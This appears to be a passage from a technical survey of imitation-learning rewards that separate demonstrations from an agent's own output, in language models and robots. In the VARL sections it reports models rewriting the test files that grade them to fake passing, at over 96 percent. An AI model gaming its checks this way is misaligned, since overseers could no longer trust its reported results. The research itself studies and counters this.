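Comparisons between the two kinds of label are hard to interpret because the methods that use them differ in many other ways. T-REX and D-REX usually beat GAIL, whose discriminator learns from the source label. For the T-REX experiments in Atari, Brown and colleagues gave GAIL ten games from a single stage of training, because poor demonstrations degrade its performance, but it still failed to learn to play well. On Hopper, however, GAIL beat D-REX by 2,700 points to 2,072.

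Tian and Goel's traffic experiment is a cleaner comparison, and source labels did clearly worse in it. But the competing labels came from a hand-designed measure, so the result is weak evidence about ranking by noise. The attempts that Tien and colleagues recorded would allow a closer test, because each has both a noise level and a true reward. Training one reward model on the noise ranking and another on the true-reward ranking would show how much worse the noise ranking does.

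## Does the same thing happen when language models are trained this way?

It does, and answer length is the clearest measured case. Wiliński and colleagues trained a chat model on a reward that distinguished GPT-5.1's answers from the model's own. When they froze the reward, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the demonstrations averaged 532. The model also did worse against a fixed opponent than before. When they kept refitting the reward, the model improved and its answers grew only slightly. Other teams have used the demonstration-beats-agent rule to raise scores in arithmetic and mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, so models can learn more than style from it.

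### Self-play against the model's own answers

Chen and colleagues began self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to copy a set of demonstrations. In each round, they had the model answer 50,000 prompts from that set, then labeled the demonstrations as chosen and the model's answers as rejected. They trained the model with the DPO loss, using the previous round's model as the reference. The newly trained model then wrote the rejected answers for the next round. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, describes this procedure as adversarial imitation.

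After four rounds, the model's average score on six public benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. More than half of the gain came in the first round, mostly from maths word problems and a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Further passes of ordinary copying added less than one point. The model therefore probably learned something beyond tone, though benchmark scores can also rise when a model starts to format its answers in the way the scoring program requires.

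One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to separate the task from the demonstrator's style. A prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration begins "I don't have access to current data" and names buses. Before SPIN training, the model gives exact percentages, which it may have made up. After one round, it opens with a similar disclaimer and gives no percentages. It may have learned not to invent figures, or just a stock phrase that happens to accompany not inventing them. The paper calls the demonstrations human, but they came from a collection of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models, so any style the model learned through SPIN came largely from those models.

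### Why SPIN can become unstable

Chen and colleagues prove that, if training reaches its optimum, each round changes the probability of an answer y as follows:

$$p_{new}(y) \;\propto\; p_{old}(y)\left(\frac{p_{demo}(y)}{p_{old}(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

The setting λ plays the same role as β in DPO. For any two possible answers, the model's log odds of choosing one over the other differ from the demonstrator's by some gap, and the formula implies that each round multiplies this gap by 1 − 1/λ. With λ at 2, the gap halves every round, and with λ at 1, it disappears in one round. At 0.5, the model overshoots by as much as it previously fell short, and then swings back. Below 0.5, the swings grow. Real training usually stops well before the optimum, which is probably why small values of λ can work for a few rounds. Chen and colleagues say that raising λ as the model nears the demonstrator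 makes training more stable.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give another explanation in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*. When the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, the two rewards cancel and the loss is the same for every possible model, so the loss no longer keeps the model from drifting. This is strictly true only when the answers match word for word. If the model has the demonstrator's distribution but the two answers in a pair differ, Chen and colleagues' proof shows that the loss is lowest when the model stays as it is. With a finite set of pairs, though, each pair still marks one of two equally good answers as worse, and the model learns from that noise.

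Wang and colleagues also found that, over successive rounds, the demonstrations received higher rewards than the model's own answers but became less probable. This can happen because SPIN's reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed since the previous round, not how probable it is. For example, an unlikely answer can become ten times more likely and still be very rare.

One version of self-play fine-tuning drops the comparison with the previous round's model and adds a third answer, written by the model before any self-play. Training ranks the demonstration above the current answer and the current answer above the old one. With a quarter of the demonstrations, this version did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on all of them. The extra comparison lets training continue after the model matches the demonstrator, but its label still depends only on which version of the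 model wrote each answer.

Chen and colleagues had already reduced the problem in practice by taking half of their rejected answers from the previous round, starting in the second round. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) built on this mixing to explore other ways to keep SPIN from changing too abruptly.

### A critic that looks for the expert

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses the rule to teach reasoning. In its method, RARO, one language model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it sees that answer beside an expert's, reasons about the pair, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer and a smaller reward for a tie. The policy gets a reward of 1 when the critic mistakes its answer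 for the expert's, and some reward for a tie. Both roles are trained together, and the critic also trains on stored pairs from earlier in training so that it doesn't forget what it has learned.

An earlier version showed the critic one answer at a time. As the policy improved, the critic could only guess, and training became unstable. Showing it both answers side by side and letting it call a tie fixed this. But allowing ties doesn't remove cues about which answer is the expert's. If the reward for a tie is 0.6 and the critic is 90 percent sure from the formatting which answer is the expert's, it gets a higher average reward by picking that answer, even if both are correct.

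RARO still improved results on tasks with right answers. On Countdown, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 13.7 percentage points above the best competing method that didn't check answers, and nearly matched training with a checker. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points on harder mathematics. The critic receives only the final answers, not the policy's reasoning. An arithmetic expression leaves little room for style, and the critic can check the arithmetic itself. These conditions favour the rule, because the easiest way to identify the expert's answer may be to find the correct one.

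In poetry, RARO raised the rate at which the model's poems beat expert poems by 19.1 points over the best competing method, with GPT-5 as the judge. Style is a large part of the task in poetry, so this result can't show whether the critic distinguished style from task.

### Learning from GPT-5's text

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, using a discriminator that they refitted throughout training. The student wrote eight answers to each prompt, the discriminator scored them, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The largest student (14 billion parameters) rose from 50.0 to 52.1 on the main test set, where GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. Training on GPT-5-Chat's answers without a discriminator reached only 50.6. Human evaluators also favored the discriminator-trained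 students, preferring them in more than half of the comparisons in almost every matchup and preferring the alternatives in under 30 percent.

The students trained to copy GPT-5-Chat reused more of its exact phrases than the discriminator-trained students did, but scored lower. The discriminator was therefore not simply rewarding stock phrases. Ye and colleagues interpret their method as capturing the teacher's "global stylistic characteristics", which are not quite the same as its ability.

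With a frozen discriminator, the student's answers had grown to as many as 1,300 tokens after about 300 training steps and no longer resembled GPT-5-Chat's. This collapse did not occur over thousands of steps when the discriminator was refitted.

Even with the refitted discriminator, all five students' answers grew longer than the teacher's on the main test set. They began at averages of 322 to 345 tokens, close to GPT-5-Chat's 329, and grew by 11 to 36 percent. The changes on the other three test sets were mostly smaller. Answers may have grown even longer during training, because the team chose which saved version of each student to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length. Judges often favour longer answers, so some of the improvement in scores may come from length.

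Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with two students and three different judges. For one student, the advantage over plain copying ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points depending on the judge. They then drew half of each discriminator training batch from a store of about 4,000 recent comparisons, while the student still trained only on its fresh answers. This change beat Ye and colleagues' method in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average. In one pair of runs, the discriminator's accuracy dropped below chance once with the store and six times without it. A steadier reward is useful, but the old comparisons carry the same source labels as the new ones.

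### How easily a text gives away its author

Researchers who build detectors for AI-written text have measured how well surface style distinguishes it from human writing. They usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC), which is the probability that a random text from one group scores higher than a random text from the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation, and below 0.5 means the order tends to be reversed. Some papers multiply it by 100. When the groups are demonstrations and agent answers, a reward model's AUROC is the share of random pairs in which it scores the demonstration higher, matching the demonstration-beats-agent rule.

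In *SV-Detect*, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026) built a detector of machine-written text from the internal activity of a language model. They also tested a basic classifier that used only simple counts of features from a hand-written list, including dashes, curly quotation marks, bold type, headings, connectives such as "Moreover", casual words such as "kinda", and length. This classifier scored between 76 and 82 on one collection of human and machine texts and between 88 and 91 on another.

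The higher scores come from a collection written by older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. The list also includes leftovers that careful data cleaning would remove, such as stray labels and stock refusals. But the full detector scored 9 to 24 points higher than the list, so the texts also differed in ways that the list missed. A reward model built from a language model could use those differences too.

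A detector that relies on style works best on the kind of text it was trained on. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that a classifier using style and word statistics had an AUROC of 0.9996 when the training and test texts came from the same dataset, and 0.904 when they came from different datasets. A reward model has the easier task, because the demonstrations and the agent's answers respond to the same prompts and the demonstrator is usually the same throughout.

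### A length shortcut in plain view

These detectors show that the cues are available, but not that a reward uses them. Wiliński and colleagues' method, PARED, makes it possible to check whether a reward uses them, because its discriminator receives only eight named numbers for each answer. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, five describe the mix of topics, and one is length. The discriminator can also use the squares and products of these numbers, and anyone can read the weight it gives to each.

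The main experiment used 4,000 demonstrations from GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children, with a separate discriminator for each audience. The agent was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. To measure quality, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Qwen model. The percentages below are the trained models' win rates, excluding ties.

| Features | Starting model | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
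|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | Fine-tuned on the demonstrations | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| All eight | Original | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Without length | Fine-tuned on the demonstrations | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Without length | Original | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Fine-tuning on the demonstrations alone gave a win rate of 79.0 percent. Training on the frozen reward with all eight features therefore undid much of what the model had already learned.

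The answers grew longer because both frozen discriminators gave positive weight to length and its square. For adults, going from 574 to 1,480 tokens added about 2.4 to the discriminator's logit through these two terms alone, which multiplies the estimated odds that GPT-5.1 wrote the answer by about ten, before interactions with other features. No term in the frozen reward penalized the model for exceeding the demonstrations' length, which it had already passed when training began.

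By the end of training, the frozen discriminators' AUC on held-out answers had fallen to 0.076, meaning they scored the agent's answer above GPT-5.1's in about 92 percent of random pairs. An agent that had learned to write like GPT-5.1 would have brought the AUC close to 0.5, so this agent had gone far beyond the demonstrations in the direction that raised the reward.

With refitting, the average length rose from 553 to 648 tokens, and the AUC ended near 0.54. In a direct comparison, the refitted model beat the frozen one 84.2 percent of the time. Removing length from the features worked about as well, and refitting the reward then made little difference. The results with and without length come from separate rounds of judging, so small differences between them mean little.

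Length stayed under control when training began from the original model, even with a frozen reward, so the shortcut depends on the starting point as well as the feature. The problem isn't unique to PARED. Wiliński and colleagues report a similar one on stories with VARL, another 2026 method, which combines a discriminator with a correctness check. Discriminators given the full text exploited length and made training unstable, while summarised features worked better.

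### What improved when the reward was refitted

The 85.8 percent doesn't show that the refitted reward captured the task. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, so any style the reward learned from them was a model's. A single model judged the results, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that it may have rewarded style or length.

The judge liked the fine-tuned model's answers better after refitted training, but not because they had become more like GPT-5.1's on the eight features. A measure of the distance between the two sets of answers roughly tripled during that training, from 0.0075 to 0.0236. The AUC stayed near chance throughout, so it barely reflected this drift.

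A comparison with a simpler reward gives mixed evidence about what the source labels added. The team also trained agents directly on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no discriminator. The agent that started from the fine-tuned Qwen model reached 73.8 percent, well below PARED. With a Gemma model as the agent, the direct scores did better, at 75.9 percent against 61.8 percent for PARED. If learning from the demonstrator's style were reliably better than rewarding two rough measures of quality, PARED should have scored higher with both models.

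The team also ran DPO on pairs that ranked GPT-5.1's answer above a saved answer from the Qwen model, which is close to a single round of SPIN. The win rate was 46.9 percent when training started from the original Qwen model, no better than without training, and 82.0 percent when it started from the fine-tuned model. This fits the earlier evidence that an agent learns more from source labels once it already resembles the demonstrator, although the team tried only one set of DPO settings.

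### Telling authors apart and choosing answers

PARED also directly tests whether a reward that can identify the demonstrator's answers can identify good ones. Wiliński and colleagues fitted new discriminators to separate GPT-5.1's answers from those of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. On held-out answers, the AUC was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. They then had GPT-OSS-20B write 16 answers to each prompt and used the discriminator to pick the best.

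The chosen answer beat a random one from the same set in 58.2 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties. That is better than chance, but modest for a discriminator that told the two models' answers apart so well. The differences between a model and GPT-5.1 are of limited help in ranking candidates that all come from that model. Tian and Goel's traffic model had a similar weakness, because training on source labels didn't teach it which of its own simulations were better. The 16 language-model answers were also often alike, which would limit any method of choosing between them.

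When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and one with neutral instructions, the discriminator's AUC fell from 0.875 to 0.676. The demonstration instructions asked for answers suited to the audience, which is the closest thing here to the task intent. Much of the original separation therefore probably came from differences between the two models that wrote the original answers. Some of those differences may be in real quality, because GPT-5.1 is also the stronger model.

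### Why refitting helped here and not with the robots

In the block-lifting experiments, refitting contributed to the problem because the discriminator relied more on irrelevant details as the agent got better at the task. In PARED, refitting removed the irrelevant detail, which was answer length. The two results are compatible because a language model can change the length of its answers, but a robot can't change the blocks' starting positions.

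Suppose, for example, that 20 percent of the demonstrations are long, against 10 percent of the agent's answers. The density ratio then favours a long answer over a short one by

$$\log\frac{0.20}{0.10} - \log\frac{0.80}{0.90} \approx 0.8$$

An agent training on this reward starts to write long answers, and by the time they make up 90 percent of its output, a refitted reward gives

$$\log\frac{0.20}{0.90} - \log\frac{0.80}{0.10} \approx -3.6$$

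The reward now penalizes the agent heavily for length, which pushes it back towards the demonstrations. A frozen reward would still add the extra 0.8. If the gripper is the wrong shade, the agent's share never changes, so the cue is just as strong after every refit.

Language models may also have cues of the second kind. A small model can't match everything a large one knows, and the two sets of text may have been processed differently. In PARED's experiment with Gemma, refitting barely reduced the AUC, from 0.810 to 0.796, so the agent's text could still be told apart from the demonstrations. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs, the discriminator also kept recognising GPT-5-Chat's answers most of the time. Neither team identified which differences remained.

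A cue that is the same in all of the agent's answers should do less direct harm here than it did to the robots. These methods compare several answers to the same prompt, so a penalty that applies equally to all of them cancels out. Ye and colleagues also use the discriminator's raw score, which, unlike the block-lifting reward, preserves the gaps between answers' scores when such a cue lowers them all. But training rescales the score differences within each group, so when answers are otherwise alike, even a slightly higher score for a mannerism can determine which answer the agent learns from.

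## When is resembling the demonstrator the right thing to reward?

Resembling the demonstrator is worth rewarding when people care about how something is done, as with natural movement or a familiar writing voice. It can also help when a second reward covers the task itself. In one arithmetic experiment, models trained only to pass an automatic check learned to rewrite the check, and cheated more than 96 percent of the time. Adding a reward for resembling the demonstrations cut the cheating rate to 1 percent. But rewarding resemblance alone barely improved the models' arithmetic.

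### Norms that nobody wrote down

Two drivers may take different routes for different reasons, but both stay in lane and keep their distance from the car in front. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) uses this example to argue that demonstrations can reveal rules that aren't part of any one driver's goal. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) learn constraints from an agent that already obeys them, because many real-world constraints are hard to specify mathematically. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) extends the idea to ethical norms, which people could then convey without an expert building each one into a reward.

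On this view, much of what looks like style is the demonstrator respecting something the reward's designer forgot. This is a good argument for using demonstrations but a weaker one for using source labels, because demonstrations contain habits as well as norms, and source labels don't distinguish between the two. A pointless steering habit can receive a higher reward than keeping a safe distance if the habit better separates drivers from the agent.

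Research on learning constraints uses extra information, such as demonstrations from drivers with different goals, to help separate each driver's goal from the constraints they all follow. A habit that all the drivers share could still be mistaken for a constraint. The new agent then gets its own goal from a separate reward.

### A style reward beside a task reward

Adversarial motion priors (AMP) apply the same division to movement. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, wanted animated characters to perform tasks while moving like the people in a set of recordings. They argue that natural movement implicitly encodes safety and energy efficiency, which also makes it useful for robots. Their reward has two parts:

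$$r = w_{task}\, r_{task} + w_{style}\, r_{style}$$

The designer writes the task reward, for example for moving in a given direction at a given speed. A discriminator supplies the style reward. It learns to output 1 for recorded movement and −1 for the character's, and its output D becomes a reward of 1 − (D − 1)²/4, with a floor of zero. For the best possible discriminator, this works out as

$$r_{style} = 1 - \left(\frac{p_{agent}}{p_{demo} + p_{agent}}\right)^2$$

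The style reward therefore still depends on the density ratio, but it stays between 0 and 1 at each step. A movement equally common in the recordings and the agent's behavior earns 0.75, and one nine times as common in the recordings earns 0.99. A logit has no upper limit, so it can reward a mannerism much more.

The discriminator receives joint angles, speeds and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body, but nothing about the character's goal. It can't distinguish walking towards the target from walking away from it, so the task reward has to make that distinction.

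Without the style reward, characters did about as well at their tasks but moved less naturally. The drawback of leaving it out is clearer in robots. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot to follow speed commands, using 4.5 seconds of recorded movement from a German Shepherd. They compared adversarial motion priors (AMP) with the task reward alone and with a set of 13 hand-written style terms. Cost of transport is the power used divided by the product of weight and speed, so lower is better.

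| Reward | Speed when told 0.4 m/s | Speed when told 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.42 | 1.61 | 5.18 to 14.03 |
| Task and hand-written style | 0.41 | 1.67 | 1.37 to 1.54 |
| Task and AMP | 0.36 | 1.52 | 0.93 to 1.12 |

The agent trained without a style reward followed its commands most closely, but it moved by vibrating its legs violently. This exploited inaccuracies in the simulator and could have damaged a real robot, so the team never tried it on one. The task reward didn't account for the engineers' need for safe movement, but rewarding agents for moving like the dog encouraged it.

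Removing the task reward causes a different problem. Peng and colleagues trained characters on the style reward alone, and these closely reproduced single recordings of cartwheels and back-flips. But when the recording showed a front flip, a character could end up just shuffling forwards without falling over. The style reward had no separate term for completing the flip.

The two rewards can also conflict. A character trained with recordings of walking, jogging and running earned 0.90 out of a possible 1 on a task that required it to move at different speeds. When the recordings showed only walking, the character never learned to run, missed the faster speeds and earned 0.46.

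### How much style to reward

Recent robot studies often give style a small share of the reward. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) gives the task reward a weight of 0.9 and the AMP style reward 0.1. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies the share by gait. Its formula caps the style reward at 0.06 per step for walking and climbing stairs, and at 0.18 for goose-stepping, where the goal is to move in a particular manner. The study removed the style reward for running and jumping.

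Wu and colleagues argue that a strong style reward would turn running into something like a fast walk. Their training curves can't establish this, because they compare goose-stepping with AMP to jumping without it. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of a drawback. An AMP agent trained with flat-ground movement data used more energy than the paper's own method on flat ground, hurdles and stepping stones, although both methods learned from the same data. Kang and colleagues suspect that the pull towards the recorded movements left the agent less able to adapt.

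Several newer methods, including *FMP* (2026), replace the discriminator with a generative model trained on the recordings in advance, and they reward movement that is likely under that model. This reward doesn't depend on telling the agent apart from the demonstrator. It remains separate from the task reward, and engineers can reuse it for other tasks.

### Passing the check in the right way

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a similar division for language models. Their method, VARL, multiplies the result of an automatic check by the discriminator's estimate that the answer is a demonstration:

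$$r = \text{check} \times D$$

The check is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, so a wrong answer gets zero reward however human it looks. The reward uses D rather than its logit because the logit can be negative. A correct answer with D at 0.3 has a logit of −0.85, so using the logit would score it below a wrong answer, which gets 0.

The discriminator trains only on model answers that pass the check, so it can't identify the model by its failures and has to use differences in how answers pass. The team also limits the discriminator's input. For bug fixing, it gets the finished code without the model's reasoning, and for stories, it gets a short description of features such as plot and tone.

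In bug fixing, the demonstrations were people's repairs to short Python programs. VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent, with edits about as small as the human ones. Training on the check alone gave similar accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to.

Training on the discriminator alone produced small edits and no gain in accuracy, which is direct evidence against expecting one learned reward to capture both task and style. Edit size is visible in every demonstration, but judging correctness requires working out what the code does. Damani and colleagues note that if the discriminator had learned correctness, it would have worked as a checker.

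For stories, the check was another language model choosing between the model's story and a human one. VARL raised the model's win rate from 2 to 22 percent, according to a different judge. Training on the check alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of the human stories.

The arithmetic experiment tested cheating. The model had to combine a few numbers to reach a target, then return its solution along with the file that tested it, so it could pass by changing the test. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, and 10 percent of them cheated this way.

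VARL raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 percent, nearly as high as the accuracy from training with a test the model couldn't change. The main alternative was to fine-tune on the demonstrations, then train on the check with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. Cheating stayed above 96 percent at every penalty strength tested, probably because a cheating answer can share many words and phrases with an honest one.

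Cheating also rose briefly under VARL, at around step 30, before falling almost to zero. The density ratio may explain the fall. If 10 percent of demonstrations cheat but 90 percent of the model's passing answers do, the best discriminator gives cheating answers a D of 0.1 and honest ones 0.9. This pressure against cheating should disappear once the model cheats only as often as the demonstrator, so the formula doesn't explain why the rate fell as low as 1 percent.

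Multiplying the two rewards also mattered. The values of D in this example are invented:

| Answer | Check | D | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| Changes the test | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

A model that can't yet do the arithmetic gains a lot by cheating if the rewards are added, but almost nothing if they are multiplied. In the experiments, adding the rewards worked much worse than multiplying them on the arithmetic task, but about as well in bug fixing, where small edits and correct code didn't conflict.

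Here the source label reflected part of the task's intent, because most demonstrations followed a rule that the check failed to enforce. Rewarding resemblance therefore discouraged cheating. It would not have done so if most demonstrators had cheated, or if the cheating had been invisible in the files the discriminator received.

### Passing as a particular person

Sometimes resemblance is the task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reply as a specific person would, in chatbot conversations and on Reddit. Researchers could use such simulators to test chatbots or study behaviour. A larger language model acts as judge. It reads the person's past messages and two replies, one real and one generated, and rates from 1 to 7 how likely the generated one is to be the real one. A rating s becomes the reward

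$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

A rating of 4 means the judge can't distinguish the model's reply from the real one. Ratings above 5 count as 5, because a reply that looks much more human than the real one has probably exploited the judge. The team saw this in early runs. The judge's instructions never change during training, so it can't start penalizing a mannerism that the model overdoes, as a refitted discriminator could. The cap limits how much reward the model can gain by exaggerating.

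Other safeguards discourage crude mimicry. The judge scores style as only one of three qualities, along with what the reply responds to and what the person was trying to do. It deducts points for copying old messages, speaking from the wrong person's point of view, attacking claims nobody made, and sounding like a chatbot. A separate penalty applies to chat replies less than 0.6 or more than 1.4 times as long as the real one, and the allowed range is narrower for Reddit.

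To check the results, the team used a different judge model and recruited 360 people to pick the real reply from each pair. The table shows how often they picked the generated reply.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on real replies | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Reward for passing as the person | 57% | 50% |

In chat, the new reward did significantly better than both fine-tuning and the reward for similar content. On Reddit, it beat only fine-tuning. Human judgments may also be a weak test, since the judge model usually identified the real reply more often than people did.

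Even here, a model can pass as someone without accurately predicting what they would say. When the model received only a short summary of the person's habits, without the messages, its replies seemed about as human to the judge but were less similar in content to the real ones. This matters for simulators meant to predict people's opinions. Wang and colleagues also warn that a model trained this way is well suited to impersonation and fraud.

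### Why this doesn't rescue a single reward

AMP and VARL work because something other than the discriminator measures the task. In the earlier example, the demonstrator usually succeeds and has a human-looking mannerism. The discriminator gives a human-looking failure a D of 0.69 and an odd-looking success 0.09. Multiplying by a check for success changes these to 0 and 0.09, so the success now ranks higher, even though the discriminator has learned nothing new about the task.

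Separate rewards also let a designer choose how to weigh the task against style. If a robot moves beautifully but ignores its commands, the designer can raise the weight on the task. A single reward learned from source labels doesn't allow this, because scaling it scales the value of the task and the mannerisms together.

A single reward can still teach the task when the demonstrator is easiest to recognise by how well it does the task. This is probably why RARO's critic improved arithmetic without a separate checker. An agent that matched the demonstrator in every respect would get both task and style right, but agents often fall short of that. In bug fixing, small edits were easier to imitate than correct ones, and the model learned only to make small edits.

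Many users of the demonstration-beats-agent rule lack a separate task reward. Following a speed command and doing arithmetic are easy to check automatically, but building a house in Minecraft isn't.

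## Which changes to training keep the reward on the task?

The most promising changes stop the label from depending on who produced the behaviour. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) tested one of them on school mathematics in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When they labelled every expert solution good and every agent solution bad, the trained agent solved 31 percent of the problems. When they also labelled agent solutions good that reached the expert's answer, it solved 56 percent. Other researchers penalise habits that only some demonstrators share, edit one step of a good attempt to make it worse, or pay for human judgement. Most of these changes need something an ordinary set of demonstrations doesn't provide, such as final answers that a program can compare, several demonstrators with different habits, or a judge's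 time.

### Comparing two versions of the agent

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, warn that a reward model trained to rank demonstrations above a language model's own answers may learn the demonstrator's choice of verbs or answer format. They therefore leave the demonstrations out of the comparison pairs. Instead, they fine-tune the language model on the demonstrations, have the initial and fine-tuned versions answer the same prompts, and label the fine-tuned version's answer as better. The label still depends on which source wrote the answer, but both sources are now versions of the same model.

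In an invented example, the demonstrator uses bullet points in 90 percent of answers and puns in 90 percent, while the initial model uses each in 10 percent. Fine-tuning raises the model's use of bullet points to 80 percent but leaves its use of puns at 10 percent. If the pairs compare demonstrations with the initial model's answers, the density ratio makes bullet points and puns worth 4.4 points each. With the new pairs, bullet points are worth 3.6 points and puns nothing. The method therefore removes the reward for style cues the model doesn't learn, but keeps most of the reward for those it does. It also removes the reward for any skill that fine-tuning fails to teach.

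Sun and van der Schaar tested this on harmlessness and helpfulness prompts, with demonstrations by GPT-4. The agents were small models, GPT-2 for harmlessness and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma for helpfulness. Each reward model picked the answer it rated best from several by the fine-tuned agent, and public reward models scored the picks. The reward learned from the two versions picked better answers than rewards trained on the demonstrations themselves, and matched or beat a reward trained on human preferences. GPT-4 also compared the picks from the two-version reward with two alternatives.

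| Prompts | Alternative | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Fine-tuned agent, no picking | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmlessness | Picks by the human-preference reward | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpfulness | Fine-tuned agent, no picking | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness | Picks by the human-preference reward | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

That result is strong for a reward learned without judged pairs. But GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers, so it may have favoured its own style. Picking among ordinary answers is also a weaker test of a reward than training an agent on it, and Tien and colleagues' rewards failed when agents were trained on them.

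Labelling pairs only by their source can still be useful. In the same study, DPO on pairs that ranked GPT-4's demonstrations above the initial model's answers outperformed DPO on human-labelled pairs for both kinds of prompt. The quality of the demonstrations probably explains this, since fine-tuning on the answers people had preferred brought almost no improvement.

### Putting both sources on both sides

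Fanconi and colleagues keep the demonstrations but put both expert and agent work in each class. Their method, R-AIRL, uses worked solutions to learn a reward for reasoning.

| Written by | Labelled good | Labelled bad |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Original solutions | Solutions with an inserted error |
| Agent | Solutions that reach the expert's answer | Solutions that reach a different answer |

A program spoils arithmetic solutions by flipping an operator's sign, changing a number slightly, or swapping the final answer with an earlier result. For the other subjects, a ChatGPT model writes plausible reasoning that ends in a wrong option. The spoiled solutions should still look like the expert's, so recognising the expert is no longer enough to predict the label.

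The earlier example of a human-looking mannerism shows how much this can change. The demonstrator displays the mannerism 99 percent of the time and the agent 5 percent. Suppose the agent now succeeds half the time and the data contain equal numbers of demonstrations, agent attempts and spoiled demonstrations.

| Labels | Reward for the mannerism |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations good, all agent attempts bad | 7.54 |
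| Agent's successes also good | 3.68 |
| Spoiled demonstrations also bad | 0 |

Whether the reward for the mannerism is exactly zero depends on the agent's success rate. If the agent succeeds only 10 percent of the time, the good class contains few of its attempts, and the mannerism still adds 2.07 points to the reward. If the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, the mannerism subtracts 2.07 points.

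Fanconi and colleagues trained three language models on arithmetic word problems, exam questions in mixed subjects, and medical exam questions. The table shows the percentage of test questions that each model answered correctly after ordinary fine-tuning on the expert solutions, after R-AIRL, and after training with a reward for correct answers.

| Questions | Model | Fine-tuning | R-AIRL | Correct-answer reward |
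|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| Arithmetic | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| Arithmetic | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| Mixed subjects | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| Mixed subjects | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| Mixed subjects | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| Medical | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
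| Medical | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine settings, but only the arithmetic gains clearly exceed the margin of error. These results come from a version that scores each solution once, at its last token. Scoring every token was less stable, and on arithmetic it left Qwen2.5-7B at 38.4 percent, far below fine-tuning.

A reward for the correct answer did better than the learned reward in every setting. R-AIRL already compares the agent's answers with the expert's, which checks correctness wherever the expert is right, although Fanconi and colleagues treat a correctness reward as unavailable to someone who has only demonstrations. For training alone, rewarding the match directly may be simpler. The learned reward is more useful on new problems, which have no expert answer. Using it to pick the highest-scoring of 16 solutions beat picking one at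 random in 26 of 27 tests.

The best evidence on the labels themselves is in the study's appendix and comes from a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic. Ranking accuracy here means how often the reward model scores a correct solution above a wrong one, and chance is 50 percent.

| Labels | Problems solved | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert good, agent bad | 31% | 62% |
| Labels based on matching the expert's answer | 56% | 77% |
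| Plus changed numbers | 58% | 78% |
| Plus swapped numbers | 56% | 84% |
| Plus flipped signs | 56% | 85% |

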